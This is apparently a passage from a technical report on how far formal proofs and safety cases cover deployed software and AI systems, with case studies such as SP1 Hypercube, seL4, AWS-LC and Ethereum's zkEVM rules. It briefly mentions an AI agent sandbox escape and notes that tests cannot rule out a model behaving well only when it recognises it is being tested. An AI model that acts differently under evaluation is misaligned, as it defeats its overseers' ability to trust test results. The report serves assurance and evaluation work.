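The verifier is a program and can have bugs. Besides the fault in Lean's faster evaluation option, Kang and Kim report that two Lean releases in 2026 fixed errors in the kernel itself, which AI systems had helped to find. One of the errors allowed a proof of a false statement. The theory is the least worrying part. If someone proved a program safe and it then failed, anyone could write down the failing run as a proof that contradicts the first. So a consistent theory can't prove a false statement of this kind, and mathematicians have studied the consistency of the standard theories for a century.

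Many projects can share a verifier, a theory and often a set of definitions, but each deployed system needs its own check of the schema. Kang and Kim give the example of an escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running AI agents. Even a valid proof about the testers' model would not have helped, because a real connection could do more than the model allowed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier has a 99.9% chance of being sound, the definitions a 99% chance of being adequate, and the schema a 96% chance of being adequate. If these are independent and the theory is consistent, the probability that all three hold is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 0.949, so the theorem has about a 5.1% chance of not applying. A perfect verifier would lower this only to about 5.0%, while halving the doubt about the schema would lower it to about 3.1%.

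### A scale of transfer

Five grades cover the guarantees assessed so far, from one that transfers fully to one that only guides design.

| Grade | What an assessor can conclude | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The theorem covers the deployed system, and its bound applies | Smoothed classifier with all its votes and the corrected arithmetic; best of 100 samples, for a given base risk |
| Conditional | The bound applies if assumptions that people have tested hold | Falcon+ with a sampler that meets the error bounds; the verified Signal test program |
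| Weakened | A theorem applies, but with a much worse bound | Privacy with shuffled batches; a policy that has only a KL limit; full-domain hash with its original proof |
| By analogy | No theorem applies, but one covers a very similar system | Original Falcon; the Signal apps on people's phones |
| Design only | The theorem is a reason to prefer one design to another | Debate training; neural approximations of pessimistic agents; Nayebi's reward structure |

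The worst row of the comparison table usually decides the grade. In the first two grades, the assessor can put the theorem's bound into the risk formula and estimate the chance that it does not apply. In the third, the assessor uses the weaker bound instead, such as 0.38 for the KL-limited policy. In the last two, the theorem gives no number, and the assessor has to rely on other evidence.

The scale excludes systems that attackers have already broken, such as Bluetooth pairing as it stood in 2018 and GKR proof systems that accept deep programs from anyone. But before the attack on Bluetooth, an assessor who knew about the missing coordinates would probably have graded it "by analogy", alongside the original Falcon. A "by analogy" grade therefore needs a date and a record of who has looked for an attack.

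Grades can also change while the software stays the same. Until December 2026, the one-bit variant of RSA signatures with a 2,048-bit key would clearly have been graded "conditional". Its proof is as sound as before, but until the details of the new weaknesses are public, nobody outside a small group can say how much assurance its bound provides.

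## Reporting a guarantee together with its gaps

A grade such as "conditional" is useful only to readers who can also see the theorem, its conditions and the software version it covers. Announcements can easily omit these details, as happened with SP1 Hypercube.

SP1 Hypercube is a zkVM, which runs a program and produces a short proof that the output is correct. The proof relies on a set of equations for each processor instruction. If the equations allowed a wrong result, someone could prove a false output. In October 2025, SP1's developer, Succinct, and the security firm Nethermind announced Lean proofs that the equations match the official definition of RISC-V, the processor design that SP1 imitates.

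Succinct's announcement, *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube*, claimed correctness for "the entire core", or 62 instructions, and listed its assumptions. Some are standard in such projects, such as that Lean's kernel is correct and that the equations were copied faithfully from Rust into Lean. Others are specific to SP1, such as that the mechanism linking the separate instructions works. The announcement added that nobody had yet proved anything about the consistency of memory. Succinct's later post, *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, advertised "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints" and omitted the list.

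In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. The other 11 had four kinds of problem.

| Problem | Instructions | Would a list of unproved steps reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| No theorem | 3 | Yes, if it includes code without theorems |
| Unfinished proof | 6 (4 of them also had the wrong specification) | Yes, but not the wrong specification |
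| Contradictory conditions, so the theorem covers no case at all | 1 | No |
| A condition that excludes valid inputs | 1 | No |

The gap in the last row hid a bug. The instruction JALR adds two numbers, sets the last bit of the sum to 0 and jumps to the resulting address, but SP1 didn't set the bit to 0. If the sum was 4,097, the program should have jumped to 4,096. Instead SP1 crashed, because it accepts only addresses that are multiples of 4. The theorem was still true because it assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, which, according to a comment in the source code, someone still had to prove. The bug could have stopped the service but could not have let anyone prove a false output. Succinct fixed it after a standard RISC-V test suite exposed it.

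Some tools now automatically produce the kind of list in the table's last column. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) presents VeriLib, a website that displays every unfinished proof and axiom in a project, with a reason for each. It would have shown the six unfinished proofs in SP1, but finding the contradictory conditions took an AI agent that listed every theorem with its assumptions and judged whether the assumptions were reasonable.

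### What to put in the report

A report needs seven items:

- the theorem, in one or two plain sentences
- the versions it covers, with hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes)
- every assumption, with the evidence for it
- the bound, at the deployed system's values
- the known differences between the proved and the deployed system, and their effect on the bound
- the events that would void the guarantee
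- the date by which someone must check it again

A slide by AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud computing division, states in one sentence a theorem about two elliptic-curve algorithms. The theorem says that running their exact machine code on either of two types of processor gives the same result as the mathematical specification. The slide also lists three main assumptions: the processor model is accurate, the specification is correct, and the proof assistant, HOL Light, is correct.

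Gunton found that the SP1 proofs specified the version of Lean but not the version of SP1. Gunton recommends naming the exact revision of both the code and the standard, and rebuilding the proofs whenever the code changes. Nethermind reports in *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* that its translation tool for another zkVM includes version identifiers in the output so that people can match proofs to code.

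The checklist in a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* for the zkVM Jolt is stricter. It requires the location of the proved instructions in the final program and evidence that the program reaches them. The guide acknowledges that, by this standard, Jolt's proofs do not yet cover Akita, a system that uses Jolt's arithmetic, because nobody has inspected a final Akita program. For a language model, the reported version should include the weights, their numerical precision, the sampling settings and the surrounding software.

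seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good example of how to report assumptions because readers can follow it without training in formal verification. Where it can, it gives the size of the unproved code, such as about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code. It also explains which proofs depend on which assumptions. For example, only the proof that secrets stay secret assumes that the processor model includes every channel through which information can leak. The page states, "We know this not to be the case", because the model leaves out timing. It also acknowledges that the developers chose by hand which conditions to prove about virtual memory, and that readers "have to trust" that they missed none.

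The kernel's history suggests that such a list is worth writing. According to seL4's overview of its proofs, nobody has found a functional error in the 10,000 lines of verified code since the developers completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in the start-up code and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers, so testers should start with the items on the list. Later proofs can also shorten the list. The abstract of the research paper *seL4* includes the compiler among the assumptions, but proofs about machine code have since removed it for some processors.

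When a library contains many algorithms, each may have its own gaps. AWS publishes a table for its cryptographic library, AWS-LC, with the processors and caveats for each verified algorithm. As of May 2024, the proof for the encryption mode AES-GCM covered only messages whose length is a multiple of 16 bytes, and it did not cover additional data, which the mode protects against tampering but does not encrypt. TLS 1.3 always supplies such data, so the proof did not cover ordinary web traffic. A careful reader could work this out from the table, but someone who had read only "AES-GCM is verified" would probably have assumed that the proof covered this traffic.

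Kobeissi noted that AWS-LC and libcrux differ in how regularly their proofs are run. AWS reruns its proofs on every change to the code, so a proof that no longer matches the code should fail promptly.

The documentation for two related libraries pairs each gap with steps to address it. The document for s2n-bignum, which supplies AWS-LC with arithmetic routines, lists 11 risks with a remedy for each, and puts planned work in italics to distinguish it from finished work. One risk arises when another project assembles the same source code on a different system. The proofs cover exact bytes of machine code, and nobody systematically checks that the new bytes match. A mismatch is a realistic concern because some assemblers do produce different bytes, according to the corresponding document for mlkem-native, an implementation of ML-KEM.

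The number of proofs can mislead. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) reports 191 proofs about mlkem-native's C code and 36 about its assembly code. The C proofs mainly rule out memory and type errors. According to the library's own document, no machine-checked proof shows that the C code computes the right answer, so the developers rely on tests for that. Reporting only the total of 227 proofs would be accurate but would hide the most important gap.

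### Wording that claims too much

The table gives two published examples and two invented ones. The guide for Jolt lists its example among sentences that people should not use.

| Wording | More accurate version |
|---|---|
| Succinct: "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints" | As of October 2025, Lean proofs show that our equations enforce the right result for 51 of 62 instructions, one step at a time, if memory and the links between steps work. |
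| a16z crypto's guide: "the final binary is verified" | HOL Light proves that these exact instructions are correct for inputs in the allowed range. We have not checked whether the released program contains them. |
| Invented: "trained with differential privacy, ε = 1.96" | ε would be 1.96 with Poisson subsampling, but we shuffle the data, and for our settings the worst case is at least 11.0. |
| Invented: "a provably corrigible agent" | If the agent plans perfectly and its reward is never wrong by more than 0.0025 points, its chance of failure in one round is at most 1%. We have measured neither. |

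People quote single sentences, so the main condition should be in the same sentence as the claim. Succinct's first announcement put its assumptions at the end, where the writer of the later post could easily omit them. Gunton also recommends that a person new to the project and an AI system review such claims before publication.

Careful wording will matter just as much if AI agents start issuing guarantees themselves. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a cryptographic proof to an action, such as approving an invoice, to show that it complies with a formal policy. Gabbay notes that the certificate does not show that the policy is the right one. If the policy's only rule is a £10,000 payment limit, an agent could certify a payment of £9,000 to a fraudster. The certificate should therefore read "within the payment limit"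 rather than "safe".

### A complete report for best-of-100 sampling

Suppose a company's internal tool answers the same 500 questions once each quarter. For each question, the server draws 100 answers from a trusted base model, and a scoring model picks one. The company could report its guarantee as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theorem | If the server draws n answers from the base model and returns one unchanged, the chance of a harmful answer is at most n times the base model's chance. |
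| Versions | Base model 3.2 at 8-bit precision (hash 7d1e40c2); server 1.8 (hash b05f93aa); question list 12; safety policy 4, which defines "harmful" |
| Assumptions | The base model's average chance of a harmful answer is at most 1 in 5 million. Evidence: a judge model flagged none of 30 million samples, spread evenly over the questions (95% confidence). The judge catches at least half of harmful answers. Evidence: it caught 190 of 200 planted ones. |
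| Bound | At most a 2% chance of any harmful answer per quarter (200 samples × 500 questions ÷ 5 million) |
| Known differences | The theorem has no retries. The server retries once after a timeout, so the bound counts 200 samples per question. Harm that builds up over several answers is outside the theorem. |
| Void if | Anyone changes a listed version, the sampling settings or the number of samples, or finds a harmful answer from the base model |
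| Check again by | 31 March 2027 |

The list of versions omits the scoring model because the bound holds however the server chooses among the answers. The company can replace the scorer as long as the new one selects answers without editing them.

The weakest entry is the judge's success rate, because planted answers may be easier to recognise than the harmful answers the base model would give. If the judge caught only 5% of those harmful answers, the same 30 million samples would support a bound no better than 20% per quarter.

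### The guarantee as one claim in a safety case

A safety case has to argue that the whole system is safe enough, and a theorem can support only part of that argument. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components: the scope in which it holds, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The versions and voiding conditions from the report belong in the scope. The theorem is a step in the argument, and each gap becomes a claim with its own evidence:

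| Claim | Evidence the company would need |
|---|---|
| The base model is harmful at most once in 5 million answers | Sample results, and a reason to trust the judge |
| The server draws at most 200 answers and returns one unchanged | Code review, and logs from the running server |
| Harm does not build up over several answers | A check that the tool keeps no memory between questions, and a review of how people combine its answers |
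| A 2% chance of a harmful answer per quarter is acceptable | An analysis of what such an answer could cause |

The theorem combines the first two claims into the 2% bound but does not support the others. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues limit the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to 10⁻⁷ per year. Our company's bound is about 8% per year, so to meet that limit the company would have to show that fewer than one harmful answer in 800,000 would lead to such an event. This may be easy for a tool that answers routine questions, but nearly all the assurance would then come from the tool's limited use rather than from the theorem.

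The same example specifies when the safety case expires. It allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the system exceeds these allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This is better than an expiry date alone, because a model can change a great deal before then.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises current safety cases for AI by comparing them with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One fault is that some cases give evidence for a claim without the argument that connects the two. The company's report has this fault. It gives the evidence, "It caught 190 of 200 planted ones", but no reason to think that planted answers resemble real ones.

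Feakins and colleagues also object that many AI safety cases justify only the decision to deploy, treating a system as safe because tests at the end of development found no serious problem. The safety argument for an aircraft engine also relies on careful decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of it. Theorems can help to answer this objection by supporting design decisions. For example, choosing best-of-100 over unrestricted optimisation limits the harm that even a badly flawed scorer can do. But the evidence about the base model is still of the kind they criticise, because it consists of tests that found no problem in 30 million samples. The company could strengthen it by documenting how it chose the training data and what it did to prevent harmful answers.

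Buhl and colleagues also want safety cases to remain in use until the system is retired, with a named person or organisation responsible for accepting the remaining risk. The report above should therefore also name whoever accepted the 2%. Their worked example uses evidence from published research, not from one deployed system, so it illustrates the method without testing it on a real case. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

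### What developers have to disclose

The law requires safety cases in some industries, including British offshore operations, where operators have had to produce them under regulations from 1992. Feakins and colleagues report that frontier AI does not yet have the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

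The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for some of the information that a gap report needs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, companies that sign must describe in a Model Report how they intend a model to behave, including which principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. Signatories also recognise, in the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), that risk assessment should consider the system's architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs.

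These two provisions would fill in much of the deployed system's column in a comparison table. Neither is specifically about theorems, so a developer who cites a guarantee should add a column for the system covered by the proof and mark the differences. The Model Report is a convenient place for this table, especially if the developer already has a procedure for revising the report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on the Code and California's frontier AI transparency law, SB-53, has separate sections on what model reports should contain and how to update them.

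## Closing the gaps

A gap report lists the differences between the proved system and the deployed one. A developer can deal with a gap in five ways: run the proved algorithm, extend the proof, replace the idealised part, enlarge the model, or leave the gap and monitor it. These take very different amounts of effort, and none of them works for every gap.

### Running the proved algorithm

This remedy needs no new mathematics, but its overhead varies enormously. Falcon's developers adopted the changes in Falcon+ with almost no overhead, while a certificate from randomised smoothing takes about 100,000 times as much computation as running the network without it.

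Engineers can reopen the gap when they adapt the algorithm to their hardware. In private training, Poisson subsampling produces batches of varying size, but graphics processors work best with a fixed size. Suppose a developer caps batches at 1,200 records when the average is 1,000, and drops any excess. The standard theorem doesn't cover dropped records. Over 10,000 batches, the chance of exceeding the cap at least once is about 4 in a million, which is more than a δ of 10⁻⁶. A cap of 1,250 reduces that chance to below one in a billion, which is small enough to account for within δ, but doing so requires a separate proof.

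### Extending the proof to what runs

Microsoft bases its proofs on production code. Its engineers write new algorithms for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure, in ordinary Rust. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the tool Aeneas translates this code into a Lean model. A theorem then states that each function returns the same result as a specification that follows the published standard almost line by line. The specification is a program, so reviewers can run it on the standard's official test cases, a check that would have exposed the wrong rounding constant in libcrux.

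Microsoft has published complete proofs for its ML-KEM and SHA-3 code, which preview versions of Windows already use. AI agents write much of the proof text, and Lean checks it. A web page for each function lists its conditions, trusted models and remaining assumptions, so an engineer who can't read Lean can notice a condition that is too strict. The proofs cover the Rust code, so users still have to trust the compiler and short hand-written descriptions of special processor instructions.

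*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) removes the compiler from the trusted base by proving a theorem about the compiled bytes of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT. The theorem covers xv6 running on eight processor cores with interrupts and power failures. It implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Chaudhuri and colleagues also started from machine code in their Signal proofs.

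The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof about 1.6 million, or 240 lines of proof per line of code. With AI agents writing the proofs, the project took 102 days. The researchers still had to design the framework and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor, which is part of what readers have to trust.

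An extended proof can still cover the wrong property. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy the xv6 theorem, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run the system and see that it responds. They have not proved that one process can't leak data to another, which may be the most important property on a shared server. Their model also allows processor cores less freedom to reorder reads and writes than RISC-V does.

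### Replacing the idealised part

Some Fiat–Shamir proofs work without a random oracle. The prover sends a commitment a, and the hash function h supplies the challenge h(a). In many protocols, a prover with a false statement can answer at most one challenge, b(a), for each commitment a. To cheat, the prover must find an a for which h(a) = b(a), so a hash function for which nobody can find such an a is enough to prevent cheating. Cryptographers call this property correlation intractability.

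In 2018 Canetti, Lombardi and Wichs built such a function from fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people run an encrypted program without decrypting it. The argument has three steps:

1. The description of h contains an encrypted dummy program. To hash a, anyone can run this program on a, and the resulting ciphertext is h(a).
2. Suppose an attacker can find an a with h(a) = b(a). Replace the dummy with a program that decrypts b(a) and returns the opposite bit. The attacker cannot tell one encrypted program from another, so the attack still works.
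3. Now h(a) decrypts to one bit and b(a) to the other. They can never be equal, so the attacker cannot exist.

The replacement program contains the decryption key, which requires an extra assumption. Peikert and Shiehian removed that assumption in 2019, producing a long-sought non-interactive zero-knowledge proof for every statement in NP, based on a standard lattice problem.

This technique is slow and limited in scope. Running an encrypted program takes vastly longer than one call to SHA-256, and h has to be complex enough to compute b. In 2021 Jawale, Kalai, Khurana and Zhang proved Fiat–Shamir secure for GKR in this way, but only for circuits up to a depth the designer fixes in advance. The technique also doesn't work for most zkVMs, because their commitments are short hashes of huge tables, and a short hash does not determine a unique bad challenge.

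### Enlarging the model

Leakage-resilient cryptography adds the side channel to the security game. Each time the device uses its secret, the attacker chooses a function f with at most λ bits of output and receives f(s), where s is the part of the secret memory in use. A scheme is leakage-resilient if the attacker's advantage stays small despite this leakage. In 2008 Dziembowski and Pietrzak constructed a leakage-resilient cipher that keeps changing its key, so the total leakage over its lifetime can exceed the length of the key.

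Real devices don't match this definition well. One recording of a chip's power use can contain thousands of numbers, far more than λ bits, even if it reveals little about the key. But the attacker in the game may choose functions that no chip computes, such as one that works out part of a future key, so designers add machinery to resist attacks that could not happen. Koblitz and Menezes's doubt about the leakage limit still applies too.

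Masking uses a more realistic model, and smart card manufacturers rely on it. The device splits each secret bit into d random bits, called shares, that combine to give the original, and it calculates with the shares. In the model of Ishai, Sahai and Wagner (2003), an attacker who reads d − 1 values inside the circuit learns nothing if the device has enough shares. Noise in the attacker's measurements also helps. If one measurement lets the attacker guess each share correctly 55% of the time, the attacker can guess the secret bit correctly 50.5% of the time with two shares and 50.005% with four. The attacker then needs roughly 100 measurements without masking, 10,000 with two shares and 100 million with four. Some operations take about d² times the work, so four shares can make them 16 times slower.

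In 2005 Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald broke masked chips that should have resisted their attack. Masking splits each secret value into random shares, but signals inside a chip arrive at slightly different times, so a circuit can briefly combine two shares before it settles. The model left out this effect because it assumed each wire took only one value per step. Later designs account for these glitches, but the expanded models still cover only the behaviour that people thought to include.

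### Leaving the gap and monitoring it

The easiest way to close a gap is often to make an assumption measurable. A server can count how many answers it draws and refuse to exceed the number in the theorem. Privacy audits similarly test training, though they can only show that a reported ε is too low.

zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a tool that runs the same program on several zkVMs and a reference simulator and reports any important disagreement. It had found seven bugs in three zkVMs by August 2026. The tool would miss an error that all the systems share.

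Monitoring cannot rule out rare failures. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, an assessor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. An alarm raised after the event also comes too late if the harm is irreversible, so dangerous actions have to be checked before they are taken.

### From conjectures to proofs at Ethereum

Every validator on the Ethereum blockchain currently runs all the transactions in each new block. With a zkEVM, a zkVM that executes Ethereum blocks, validators could check one short proof instead. But anyone who could forge a proof could create money from nothing.

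In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked developers to aim for 128 bits of security, meaning that forging a proof should take about 2¹²⁸ operations, though it would accept 100 bits in the first months. Proofs had to stay under 300 KiB and could not depend on a trusted setup, a ceremony that produces public parameters from a secret. The foundation left stricter rules about unproved conjectures for later.

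Many zkEVMs relied on such conjectures. Their provers write a computation as a large table and extend each column with redundant values to form a Reed–Solomon codeword. The verifier checks random positions and, to save work, a random combination of the columns. This is safe if the code has a proximity gap, which means roughly that if enough combinations of two columns are close to the code, both columns are too (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*).

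The number of checks needed depends on how far from the code this property holds. If a false column differs from every codeword in a fraction θ of positions, one check misses the difference with probability 1 − θ, so it provides −log₂(1 − θ) bits. The table is for codes of rate ρ = 1/2, where the extended column is twice as long as the original.

| Distance the analysis uses | Status | Bits per check | Checks for 128 bits |
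|---|---|---|---|
| θ = (1 − ρ)/2 = 0.25 | Proved | 0.415 | 309 |
| θ just below 1 − √ρ ≈ 0.293 | Proved | About 0.5 | About 256 |
| θ just below 1 − ρ = 0.5 | Conjectured until 2025 | About 1 | About 128 |

A system with 128 checks could therefore advertise 128 bits when its developers could prove only 64.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved several conjectures of the kind in the last row. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) later gave a simple counterexample for a more specific family of codes. The counterexample applies only close to the limit 1 − ρ, so a more modest conjecture might still be true, and a false conjecture does not by itself give an attack. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proved good results for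 randomly chosen codes, but these don't cover the highly structured codes that deployed systems use.

In December 2025 the foundation stopped accepting conjectures. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, warned that "what was advertised as 100 bits might actually be 80" and announced three milestones. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, moved the last milestone from the end of December to the beginning of the month.

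| Deadline in 2026 | Proved security | Largest final proof | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February | No minimum | No limit | All circuits entered in a shared calculator |
| End of May | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Overview of how the parts fit together |
| Early December | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Security argument for the whole design |

The calculator, Ethereum's *soundcalc*, takes each system's parameters and calculates the bits of security under the two proved distances. θ appears only in the analysis, so a developer can get a figure that rests on proved results without changing any code. In December 2025 the calculator still displayed a figure based on a conjecture for reference, but that figure was gone by April 2026.

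The security firm Cantina's audit of OpenVM, one of these zkVMs, includes such a calculation. The random challenges come from a set of about 2¹²³·⁴⁸ numbers. Combining a large table of values loses 39.87 bits, which leaves 83.61. The prover must also solve a puzzle before each attempt, which adds 16 bits for a total of 99.61. The random position checks reach 100 bits, but the weaker part determines the result, so this configuration fell slightly short of 100.

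The calculator estimates only the security of the interactive protocol, before the Fiat–Shamir transform. The written security argument is supposed to cover the connections between components, but the Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) lets developers assume that they have implemented each component correctly.

In February, Sun (2026) announced in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension* that OpenVM 1.5.0 had reached the 100-bit security level. OpenVM's developer, Axiom, later recommended version 2.0 for production, with 100 bits of proven security and proofs under 300 kB. On 16 graphics processors, version 2.0 proves 99% of blocks within 6.3 seconds. It meets the May security target and the December size limit but falls 28 bits short of the December security target.

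*Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the unanswered mathematical questions, and the Ethereum Foundation offers a prize for answers. In August the foundation also opened a public contest in which people use AI agents to raise a proved bound towards 128 bits, with Lean checking every entry. The announcement, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026), acknowledges that deployed systems fully reach their 128-bit target only if the conjectures hold.

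Ethereum does not yet depend on these proofs. In October, researchers were producing them on a test network, but validators there still ran the transactions themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026).

The calculator doesn't measure anything that would have revealed several serious bugs in 2026. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that an OpenVM library accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a dishonest prover could make false equations pass. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) describes a bug that could make a verifier accept a proof of an invalid computation. Having 128 bits of security instead of 100 would not have made either attack harder. Moving from conjecture to proof was worthwhile because it removed an assumption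 that turned out to be false. The last 28 bits mainly provide a margin against future surprises, and developers would probably reduce the risk more by checking the code.

Another of the foundation's early rules looks wise after December 2026. Some zkVMs can shorten a proof by wrapping it in another that relies on the elliptic curve BN254 and a trusted setup, but the 2025 rules excluded wrappers of this kind. A wrapped proof is no stronger than its wrapper, however many bits of security the inner proof has. Halvorsen (2026) reports in *Buterin* that on 6 December the foundation told people to treat BN254 as insecure, and Abrams (2026) adds in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that today's computers can attack it.

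### Choosing a remedy

An assessor can first estimate how much each gap contributes to the total risk, then compare remedies for the gap that contributes most. The arithmetic for the estimate is the same as for the chance that a theorem does not apply.

Suppose an AI system writes one plan a week, or about 50 a year, for a company to carry out. Its developers trained it with a KL penalty and measured a divergence of 4.6 nats from a trusted base model. Tests suggest that the base model writes a catastrophic plan once in a million. The developers want to claim that their system makes such plans at most 100 times as likely, which would limit the risk to 0.5% a year (50 × 100 × 10⁻⁶). The assessor finds four gaps and makes rough estimates for each:

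| Gap | Chance that it matters | Risk per year if it does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training made catastrophic plans more than 100 times as likely | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| The base model's true rate is ten times the tested one | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harm builds up over several plans | 2% | 15% | 0.3% |
| The server runs a different version | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

Adding the 0.5% that the claim itself allows brings the total to about 3.4%. Training accounts for almost 60% of this, and would still be the largest item if the assessor had overestimated it threefold.

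The company could switch to best-of-100, which means drawing 100 plans from the base model and using the one with the highest score. If a plan costs $2 to generate, the annual cost rises from $100 to $10,000. The factor of 100 then follows from the theorem, which removes the first row and lowers the total to about 1.4%. The company may lose some of the skill the system gained in training.

**Prove a pointwise bound.** Nobody can show that training reached the exact optimum, so the cap of e^(1/β) is not available. But the company can enforce a cap with a filter. The trained system writes a plan a, and the software calculates its probability π(a) under the trained system and γ(a) under the base model. If π(a)/γ(a) is at most C, the company uses the plan. Otherwise it draws a fresh plan from the base model. Every plan then has probability

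Q(a) ≤ (C + 1) × γ(a),

because it can come from the trained system with probability at most Cγ(a), or from the base model with probability at most γ(a). With C = 100, this is almost as good as best-of-100, and it needs only one or two plans a week. But a divergence of 4.6 nats means that the logarithm of the ratio averages ln 100, so the filter might reject around half of the plans. Raising C to 1,000 would keep more of them but allow a risk of about 5% a year.

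One way to close the gap is to test the trained system itself. To show with 95% confidence that at most one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic, experts would have to review about 30,000 plans and find none catastrophic. At $50 each, the reviews would cost $1.5 million. The result would hold only for situations like those in the test, and only if the system behaves the same way when it recognises that it is being tested.

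Best-of-100 is the best choice here. The filter is cheaper, but in about half the weeks it would give the company an ordinary plan from the base model, whereas best-of-100 always picks the highest-scoring of a hundred plans. Testing costs 150 times as much and proves less.

The company can then reduce the number of samples. With best-of-30, the theorem allows a risk of 0.15% a year, the contribution from the base model's uncertain rate also falls to 0.15%, and the total is about 0.7%. The plans will score somewhat lower but take less compute to generate. The largest remaining gap is harm that builds up over several plans. Neither best-of-n nor the filter helps with that, so someone has to review the plans as a group.

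### Gaps that no current method closes

Some gaps remain whichever remedy a developer tries. Nobody knows how to guarantee that training a large network will reach an equilibrium of the debate game, so developers can't run the algorithm that the proof covers. They also can't extend the proof to the trained weights or use tests to confirm that training reached an equilibrium. Exact Bayesian inference over a set of models that includes the real world is also infeasible.

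A second group of gaps exists because neither programs nor people can reliably judge whether an answer is harmless. A developer can replace "harmless" with a narrower property that software can check, but the guarantee then covers only that property. Monitoring also can't rule out that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

No one can currently prove that the problems behind most cryptography are hard. Designers can reduce their dependence on any one problem by combining two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Many internet connections already do this by combining an elliptic-curve scheme with ML-KEM.
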